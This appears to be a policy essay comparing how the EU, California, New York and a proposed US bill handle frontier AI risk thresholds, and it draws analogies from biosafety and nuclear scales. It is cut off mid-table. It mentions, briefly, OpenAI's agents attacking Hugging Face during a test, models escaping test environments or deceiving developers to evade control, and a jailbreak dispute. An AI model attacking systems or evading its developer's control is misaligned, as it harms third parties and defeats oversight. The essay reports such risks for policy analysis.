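Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to notify the European Commission about them and to assess and mitigate their systemic risks. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can sign to help show they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and companies that do not sign have to show it another way.

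### Who sets the tiers in the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text, which independent experts drafted over nine months. Under its safety chapter, each signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for its own models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model being assessed has not reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak testing. It also describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable by these criteria.

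The Code requires all signatories to set tiers for the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's main policy leaves out cyber attacks and OpenAI's leaves out persuasion, but both companies signed the Code and so need tiers for both. Anthropic's cyber tiers are in a separate compliance document.

The Code is less clear about what makes a tier measurable. Its glossary defines "appropriate" and "including" but not "measurable", and elsewhere it accepts risk estimates as loose as a score of "moderate". A benchmark score would surely qualify as measurable, but Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that has "substantially" accelerated progress might not.

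The rule about an unreached tier has clearer consequences. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels on its published scale. If OpenAI used the same two levels for its EU duties, the rule would have required it to add a third.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives each framework unredacted within five business days of the company's final approval. It also receives a report on each model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the Office to approve either document, but it does require tiers to be "appropriate" and frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The Office could therefore cite one company's strict tiers as evidence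 that another's are too lax.

The minimum for security is more specific. Every signatory must plan to protect its models against insiders and against outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced cyber professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Even this minimum has an exemption, based on marginal risk, for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

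### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can also require safeguards or have a model withdrawn, but its first choice is technical discussions with companies.

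According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Two days later, Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data.

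OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If regulators took that view of formal tiers, companies would have a reason to avoid placing a model in a high tier.

By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Nobody outside the Commission therefore knows what it would treat as an inadequate tier. Some experts think the Act does not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment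 and affects the EU market.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

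- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers fewer harms than companies and researchers usually discuss. It seems to exclude a cyber attack that a criminal closely directs with a model's help, although most of the cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated involves human attackers. The law also excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't claim this exclusion by arguing that a rival's model already gives the same answers.

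Coverage depends on training compute and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer has trained or begun training such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, so a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue has lighter duties, however capable its models are.

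California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The company must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses them, and must then comply with that framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A false statement about compliance counts as a violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

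The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths, compared with California's 50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also identified large developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue. In March 2026, New York adopted California's definitions of catastrophic risk and large developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

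The New York State Senate's amended text, *S. 8828*, still goes further than California's in a few places. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new state office can make rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. The text doesn't explicitly give the office power to set capability thresholds, and companies are still penalised for breaking their own frameworks.

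### One model under three laws

Suppose two companies, each with $20 billion in annual revenue, have identical copies of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model completes AISI's simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 trials. Company A's framework limits a model to vetted customers if it completes the full attack even once. Company B's framework does so only if a model succeeds in more than half its attempts against a network with active defences, and this model does not.

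| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model is covered | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; developer's revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Cyber threshold | The company defines measurable tiers, at least one above the model | The company describes how it sets thresholds | The company describes this in detail |
| At release | Full report to the AI Office; company must find the risk acceptable | Public summary of risk assessments | Same as California |
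| If the company rewrites its threshold | Changelog, and new text to the AI Office within five business days | New text and a justification published within 30 days | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

*The EU column assumes that both companies have signed the Code of Practice.*

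In California, two companies can treat identical models differently and both comply, because Company A's stricter framework requires it to restrict its model and Company B's lets it release to everybody. If Company A also releases its model to everybody, it breaks its own framework and risks a penalty, while Company B faces none for the same release. A common floor would treat the two releases alike.

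The penalty is small, at 0.005% of Company A's revenue, though a lawsuit could also harm its reputation. It still gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because precise ones are easier to break and easier to prove broken. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can comply by considering one. The clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors do are also part of its framework, so a company that uses one properly is still complying with it.

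Both companies could comply in the EU too, but Company B would be in a weaker position. It would have to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could disagree. EU law requires companies to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what they have promised. The Commission could therefore order more safeguards, and a 3% fine would come to $600 million. In effect, it could set a minimum standard for one company at a time, although it has not publicly done so.

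None of the three regimes would require a company to get approval before changing its threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its upper biological threshold in May 2026, a regulator applying these rules could have asked only for notice and an explanation, except that the EU could also have challenged the new threshold under the general duty.

### Why lawmakers started from compute

SB 53 shows fairly clearly why compute appeals to lawmakers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still identify the frontier. The law directs the department to favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Training compute is simple to use and can be assessed before training, and outsiders can at least estimate it, whereas developers can't apply a capability threshold before training.

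Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the specific compute thresholds, and notes that the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter raise a similar concern about the lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

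A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. If training efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would fall below the EU's threshold after a little more than two years. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, can also give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training.

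California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably already excludes some of the world's most capable models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so if Anthropic's figures include everything SB 53 counts, those models are not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic would not have to publish a report on them or apply its legal framework to them. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any that used more than 10²⁵.

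Compute is more defensible as a first filter for which companies a regulator should examine. The EU's rebuttal procedure partly treats it this way, since a provider can use evidence about capability to overturn its classification. The chairs urged the Commission to make that procedure fast and reliable, and to explore capability-based thresholds.

### The worry that legal definitions will diverge

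Maldonado expects the legal definitions to drift apart as technology changes. So far, American states' definitions have mostly converged. New York adopted California's definitions, and Illinois and a draft bill in Congress use California's definition of a frontier model. But each legislature can amend its own text, and the procedures differ. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation, while California's department can only send recommendations to the legislature. SB 53 directs the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purpose, which should limit the drift within the United States.

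European and American rules already differ in more than the tenfold gap in compute. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks but is not in the American definition of catastrophic risk. The incident rules also differ. The Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face under the Code, if the AI Act covers tests at all, but not in California.

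### The case for letting companies write the thresholds

The main argument for this design, as for separate frameworks in general, is that the science is immature and companies can replace an outdated test faster than a legislature can amend a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also sees value in making companies write the tiers down early. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but they must choose in advance, so they can't simply adjust their tolerance when a release decision is due.

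This protection is limited because the Code requires a company to have a framework in place two weeks before release but sets no waiting period for later changes. A company could revise a tier shortly before launching a model if it recorded how and why, though the record would at least make any weakening visible.

Disclosures are also becoming easier to compare. SB 53 lists ten subjects that every large developer's framework must address, and New York uses nearly the same list. METR (2025) published a template that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, so one document could largely serve both. But its example tiers are not official, and two companies could complete every section and still set thresholds that no common test can compare.

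The AI Office is in the best position to compare companies' frameworks because it receives full frameworks and model reports from every signatory, while the public may get only summaries. It can also ask for samples of test results and details of how a company ran its evaluations. It could use this material to find where companies' tiers already coincide and which tests would work across several of them. The chairs urged the Office to use what it learns in international discussions. They also backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

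## Proposals for tiers set by regulators

A regulator could define risk tiers itself, using the companies' threat models and tests. It would publish a single scale for all companies, and the companies would still do most of the testing.

The main attraction of a common tier is that it would put the same restrictions on equivalent models. In the earlier example of two companies with identical models, Company A, which had written the stricter framework, would no longer lose customers for being careful, and neither company could cite the other's release to justify its own.

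How much risk the public bears is only partly a technical question, and Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* that governments and public deliberation should settle it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also call regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They expect people to struggle to agree on these limits, but note that companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

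A regulator could also look at the total risk from all companies. Suppose five companies each estimate that their model adds 40 expected deaths a year. If each model helps different attackers, the total is 200, but if the same attackers would use whichever model they could get, the total is 40 and withdrawing one model would not prevent any deaths. A company that sees only its own users cannot tell which is true, but a regulator with reports from all five could try to find out.

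### Tiers based on expected harm

Caputo and colleagues propose defining tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm wherever analysts can estimate both. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They wrote their memo after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

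Where the numbers are too uncertain, experts would write a set of representative scenarios. A scenario that happened in full would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. Tiers based on capabilities would be the last resort, because a capability test shows what a model can do but not who will use it or what might stop them.

The memo treats cybersecurity as a good candidate for numerical tiers because organisations already report attacks and small harms from AI should appear before large ones. But Anterola and colleagues' later cyber estimate spans a tenfold range, which shows that such estimates still need to become much more precise.

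Under the memo's proposal, a safety buffer would account for uncertainty by placing borderline models in the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is poor and in the more dangerous tiers. Companies would classify a model repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training. They would reclassify it after release if the threat changed, such as when someone found a new jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards).

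Caputo and colleagues leave open how a model's tier should determine its safeguards. A regulator could let companies choose any mix of safeguards that reduces the risk enough, which would reward cheaper and better methods, or it could require specific safeguards whatever they cost. Letting companies choose depends on knowing how much each safeguard reduces risk, and few such figures exist. Requiring specific safeguards therefore seems better for now, at least for protecting model weights.

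### One model in four tiers

On an invented scale, Tier 1 covers models that add less than one expected death a year, Tier 2 covers 1 to 10, Tier 3 covers 10 to 100, and Tier 4 covers more than 100. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 2,000 people, each attempt made with its help adds two expected deaths.

| Release condition | Attempts a year using the model | Added deaths a year | Tier | Response fixed in advance |
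|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | Protect the weights and monitor use |
| Vetted customers | 2 | 4 | 2 | Check identities and keep records |
| Public access with filters | 20 | 40 | 3 | Outside auditor confirms safeguards before release |
| Downloadable weights | 100 | 200 | 4 | No release |

The model's capability is the same in every row. The usual objection to capability thresholds is that capability alone does not determine harm. A scale can address this by including the release condition. A model's tier can also change even if the model stays the same. If someone published a jailbreak that made the filters useless, and attempts rose to 100 a year, public access would move to Tier 4.

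The safety buffer matters just as much. If the regulator tripled every estimate to allow for error, the estimate for vetted access would rise to 12 deaths (Tier 3) and the estimate for public access to 120 deaths (Tier 4), so the size of the buffer would decide whether the public got the model. The scale also understates the risk of internal use because it leaves out harm without a human attacker, such as the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

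### Working back from harm to capability

Koessler and colleagues would not let estimates like these decide a release by themselves. They see advantages in risk thresholds, which address the harm itself and let a regulator treat cyber attacks and weapons consistently by counting the harm from both in deaths or dollars. But there are few past incidents to base estimates on, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low one.

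They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The regulator or company first decides how much harm is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to that harm, and works out the capability level at which the harm would exceed the limit.

With the invented numbers above and a limit of 100 added deaths a year, the calculation is

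highest acceptable rise in the chance of success = limit ÷ (attempts × deaths per success)

For public access with filters, this gives 100 ÷ (20 × 2,000), or 0.25 percentage points. For downloadable weights, it gives 100 ÷ (100 × 2,000), or 0.05 percentage points. Testers would then look for a result that indicates a rise of that size. The same limit on harm therefore produces a capability threshold five times stricter for downloadable weights.

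Both groups want society to set a limit on harm, but they disagree about what a company or regulator should consult when deciding whether to release a model. For a scheme shared between countries, Koessler and colleagues' approach seems more workable at present, because two auditors are more likely to agree on a test result than on the number of would-be attackers. The threshold would still depend on weak estimates, so the regulator would need to publish its calculation and repeat it as attackers and defences change.

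The approach also suggests a division of labour in which companies run the tests, since they know most about what their models can do. Governments would supply the number of attempts and the limit, since they hold intelligence about malicious groups and weak points in infrastructure.

### What Anthropic and Congress have proposed

The two most detailed American proposals do not go this far. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asked for binding obligations on developers. The following month, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its requirements vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

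| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer, under minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | The developer, with review by an independent evaluator | The developer; a licensed verifier also assesses the largest companies |
| Who can block a model | A government agency, either directly or through a court | The Secretary of Commerce |

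The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies rather than models into tiers. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill uses the same harm figures as California's law but also covers a model's help with cyber weapons. Unlike California's law, it therefore appears to cover attacks that people direct with a model's help.

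Under the bill, each developer states its own thresholds. The Commerce Department must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and these must address how developers identify their thresholds. The department might use that power to set a common minimum standard for thresholds, but the bill doesn't require this.

Its standard for acceptable risk is looser than a tier. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an official valued a model's yearly benefits at $100 billion and each life at $10 million. A 1% yearly chance of killing a million people would have an expected cost of $100 billion, so safeguards that kept the chance slightly lower would be adequate. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count eventually, but they advise against such comparisons until researchers can measure benefits much better.

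Licensed verifiers might not make companies comparable either. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the department decides whether they are adequate. Unless the department required some common tests, two verifiers could reach different verdicts on equivalent models. The bill requires a developer to respond in writing to a verifier's recommendations within 14 days but not to carry them out, although regulations could add that duty.

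Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and automated research. It offers several options for letting an agency block a model. The agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would let whoever wrote the evaluation decide what counts as "significant".

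The framework also recommends "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". To do this, an agency would need a common way to tell which models are equivalent and a rule for what each level requires. Together, these would be close to shared tiers, which the framework does not propose.

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release.

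Anthropic's later proposals differed from its first. The Next Web reported in October that the company had circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. In November, Amodei set out broader principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, and government power to block risky training as well as releases. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

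*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government had no published tiers when it suspended access to two models in June 2026. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. On 10 June, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

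Two days later, Anthropic received an export control order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. The company switched off both models for every customer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a business using the models could also break export rules if its internal software automatically sent a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

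The order did not detail the danger. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak said to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company described the method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

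On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, reported in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company also added a safeguard against the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

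The public evidence doesn't show who was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the government treated two companies' equivalent models differently. If the government was right, the public could get the abilities of a model that Anthropic itself had thought too risky for general release. With a published scale, both sides would have known to investigate how many attackers could use the jailbreak and what it let them do, though the scale itself would not have resolved the dispute.

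Restricting access by nationality was also a poor substitute for a release condition, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. By 26 June officials had moved towards a more sensible distinction by letting vetted organisations use the less restricted model while the public version stayed offline, but nobody outside knew the criteria. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and The AZB reports that observers questioned how the authorities chose them.

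Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models. No public evidence shows that the dispute motivated the order, but without a stated threshold, outsiders had no good way to rule it out.

The order did let officials act quickly on a danger that perhaps no scale would have listed, and any system of tiers would need an emergency power alongside it. The FRONTIER Act's version would improve on the June order by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to describe the danger, state what would end an order and usually give the company a chance to fix the problem first. The company could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence.

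Even so, the whole 18-day suspension could have happened under the bill without a judge reviewing the evidence. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and courts generally cannot review it until the Secretary issues a final one. The bill would make its procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a government might still try to use export controls by giving a different national security reason. The Secretary must apply any relevant assessment methods the department has published. A tier scale would be an obvious one to publish, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

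### Expertise, ageing rules and capture

Regulators know less about the models than the companies do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges the old argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The same problem would affect tiers set by regulators, who would need tests to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

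A regulator could build on existing work, however. AISI, a public body, has already run the same simulated cyber attack on rival companies' models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes handing the checking to private bodies only gradually, as a healthy market for it develops. The government would approve these bodies and keep the power to act when they fail. Such checking works where a usable test exists. In biology, where companies have not agreed on one, a regulator's tiers would be about as vague as the companies' own. Regulators' lack of expertise is therefore a better reason to begin with cyber attacks than to leave every threshold to the companies.

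Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. Amodei warns, based on Anthropic's experience with its own framework, that minor requirements could take up 95% of a company's compliance work while the rules miss some of the biggest dangers. The figure is illustrative, but the concern is sensible, and it is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

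One remedy is to put the acceptable level of harm in law and the capability tests in regulations that officials can change. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds stay relevant longer because they do not prescribe particular safeguards. But officials must be able to lower thresholds as well as raise them. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would review the compute threshold every two years and could only raise it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 may already be below it, in which case the Secretary could not use the emergency power against them. Anthropic's proposal sets a compute threshold a tenth as high and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

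A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to keep their models just below it, or to measure in a way that puts them there. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the final result. A buffer would also help. In Anthropic's biological trials, Claude Opus 4.5 came just short of the signal of 2. There is no sign that Anthropic aimed for that result. A 10% buffer would have lowered the signal to 1.8, and the model would have reached it. Companies could still aim just below the lower signal, but this would be less dangerous because their models would be further from the level that worries people.

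Companies may also look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Its framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act lets the largest developers hire a licensed verifier of their choice, although the department can demand an extra assessment.

The remaining objection is that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. One version of this objection is that heavy requirements keep out small competitors, but the thresholds in both proposals exempt companies with little revenue and modest spending on AI. A new company that spent billions would still bear the compliance costs, though it could presumably afford an auditor.

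There is more evidence for the opposite danger, that large companies will keep the rules weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic's October draft would also have made it harder for the government to block a model. A regulator that borrowed companies' threat models and tests would be especially exposed to this influence, because the companies would know best which version of a test their next model was likely to pass. The regulator would need to choose the pass mark itself, publish its reasons and pay for some testing by people the companies do not fund.

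## Scales from biosafety, nuclear power and aviation

Several industries already grade danger on scales that many countries share. Caputo and colleagues pointed to nuclear and aviation practice when they proposed risk tiers for AI. But the scales have different purposes. Laboratories choose precautions by biosafety level, governments use the nuclear event scale to explain how bad an accident was, and aviation regulators use severity classes when deciding whether an airliner may carry passengers.

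### The four biosafety levels

The American levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the latest version of a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published since 1984. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design, and adds to the requirements of the level below. At level 1, staff usually work on open benches, and the laboratory doesn't have to be closed off from the rest of the building, according to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*.

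| Level | Suitable for | Main containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-known microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard good practice, no special equipment |
| 2 | Microbes that pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access during work; ventilated cabinets for tasks that create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all open work; air flows into the laboratory from outside |
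| 4 | Dangerous microbes, often untreatable, with a high risk of infection through the air | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment, because one organism may need different levels depending on what staff do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, CDC guidance allowed routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but called for level 3 for growing the virus.

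Laboratory directors and lead researchers assess the risk together with committees at their own institution, according to *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the American manual. The manual is advisory. Its editors at CDC and NIH write that they did not intend it as a regulation, though they recognise some people use it as one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a similar manual in 1983 and encouraged countries to write national codes based on it. WHO now calls its manual a "de facto global standard". Countries therefore came to share a vocabulary and sets of precautions without a treaty, though each institution still did most of the rating itself.

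### WHO's move away from fixed levels

Earlier editions of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. Many people assumed that the two matched, so that a microbe in risk group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory. The foreword to the fourth edition (2020) calls this a misconception, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. A closed vial of blood containing Ebola virus, for example, poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

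The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* dropped the risk group and biosafety level classifications (UAB's university biosafety office, *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published*, 2021), but it kept three graded sets of precautions. Every laboratory meets the core requirements. If these leave too much risk, it adds heightened control measures chosen to suit the work. Maximum containment measures are for work in which an accident could be catastrophic. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the laboratory has to add more controls or stop the work.

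WHO had practical reasons for the change:

- Laboratory methods had become safer. WHO notes that many laboratories now diagnose infections with molecular tests such as PCR, which replaced the far riskier method of growing the microbe.
- A review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, such as poor training or missing protective equipment, had caused most of them. Failures of the building or its equipment were less often to blame.
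- Poorer countries needed precautions they could afford to maintain.

The American manual moved in the same direction that year but kept its four numbered levels. Two leading authorities agreed that the activity matters as well as the microbe, but not on whether numbering the levels helps people remember this.

### What the change means for AI tiers

Anthropic modelled its original AI Safety Levels only "loosely" on the American biosafety levels. It chose safeguards according to a model's capabilities, which is close to choosing a laboratory by the microbe's risk group, an approach WHO had rejected three years earlier.

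Anthropic later stopped organising its recommendations around its levels because it often could not establish how dangerous its model was. WHO generally knew how dangerous a microbe was, but objected that this did not settle the risk of a particular activity. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Viruses change too, but rarely enough during one study to make its results outdated.

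AI tiers that fixed one set of safeguards for each capability would repeat the mistake WHO describes. The same model can pose different risks when offered only to vetted customers than when released as a public download, just as a virus can in different laboratory procedures. But regulators could still use tiers, since WHO kept graded sets of precautions and only stopped matching them automatically to the hazard. The imaginary scale in the previous section works in much the same way, placing one model in four tiers depending on its release conditions.

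When each activity is assessed separately, two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same case. WHO asks laboratories to standardise their assessments so that they are repeatable and comparable. AI companies don't yet have a standardised method. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that replacing levels with safety arguments creates this problem, since one actor's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

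Laboratories can probably be trusted with more discretion than AI companies, because researchers who underestimate the danger of a pathogen are often the first to fall ill, along with their close colleagues. An AI company that underestimates the danger of its model may gain customers while other people bear the harm. A shared AI scheme should therefore leave less room for judgment than WHO's biosafety manual does. It could set minimum safeguards for each combination of capability and release condition, and allow assessments to add safeguards but not remove them.

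Biosafety also had a long record of accidents to draw on. CDC and NIH cite surveys that found 4,079 laboratory infections, 168 of them fatal, between 1930 and 1978. There is no similar record for AI-assisted weapons.

Biosafety also differs from AI in that a level 4 laboratory is meant never to let a virus out, whereas an AI company earns money by giving people access to its model. Biosafety is therefore a better guide to how companies should handle models internally, including security and staff training, than to how they should release them.

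### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) began in 1990, after nuclear accidents in the previous decade attracted worldwide press attention. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it, drawing on French and Japanese scales. The rules below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

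INES has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. At the upper levels, officials can rate an accident by how much radioactive material escaped, expressed as the equivalent amount of iodine-131 in terabecquerels (trillions of atomic decays a second).

| Level | Name | Approximate release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
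| 7 | Major accident | Over 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
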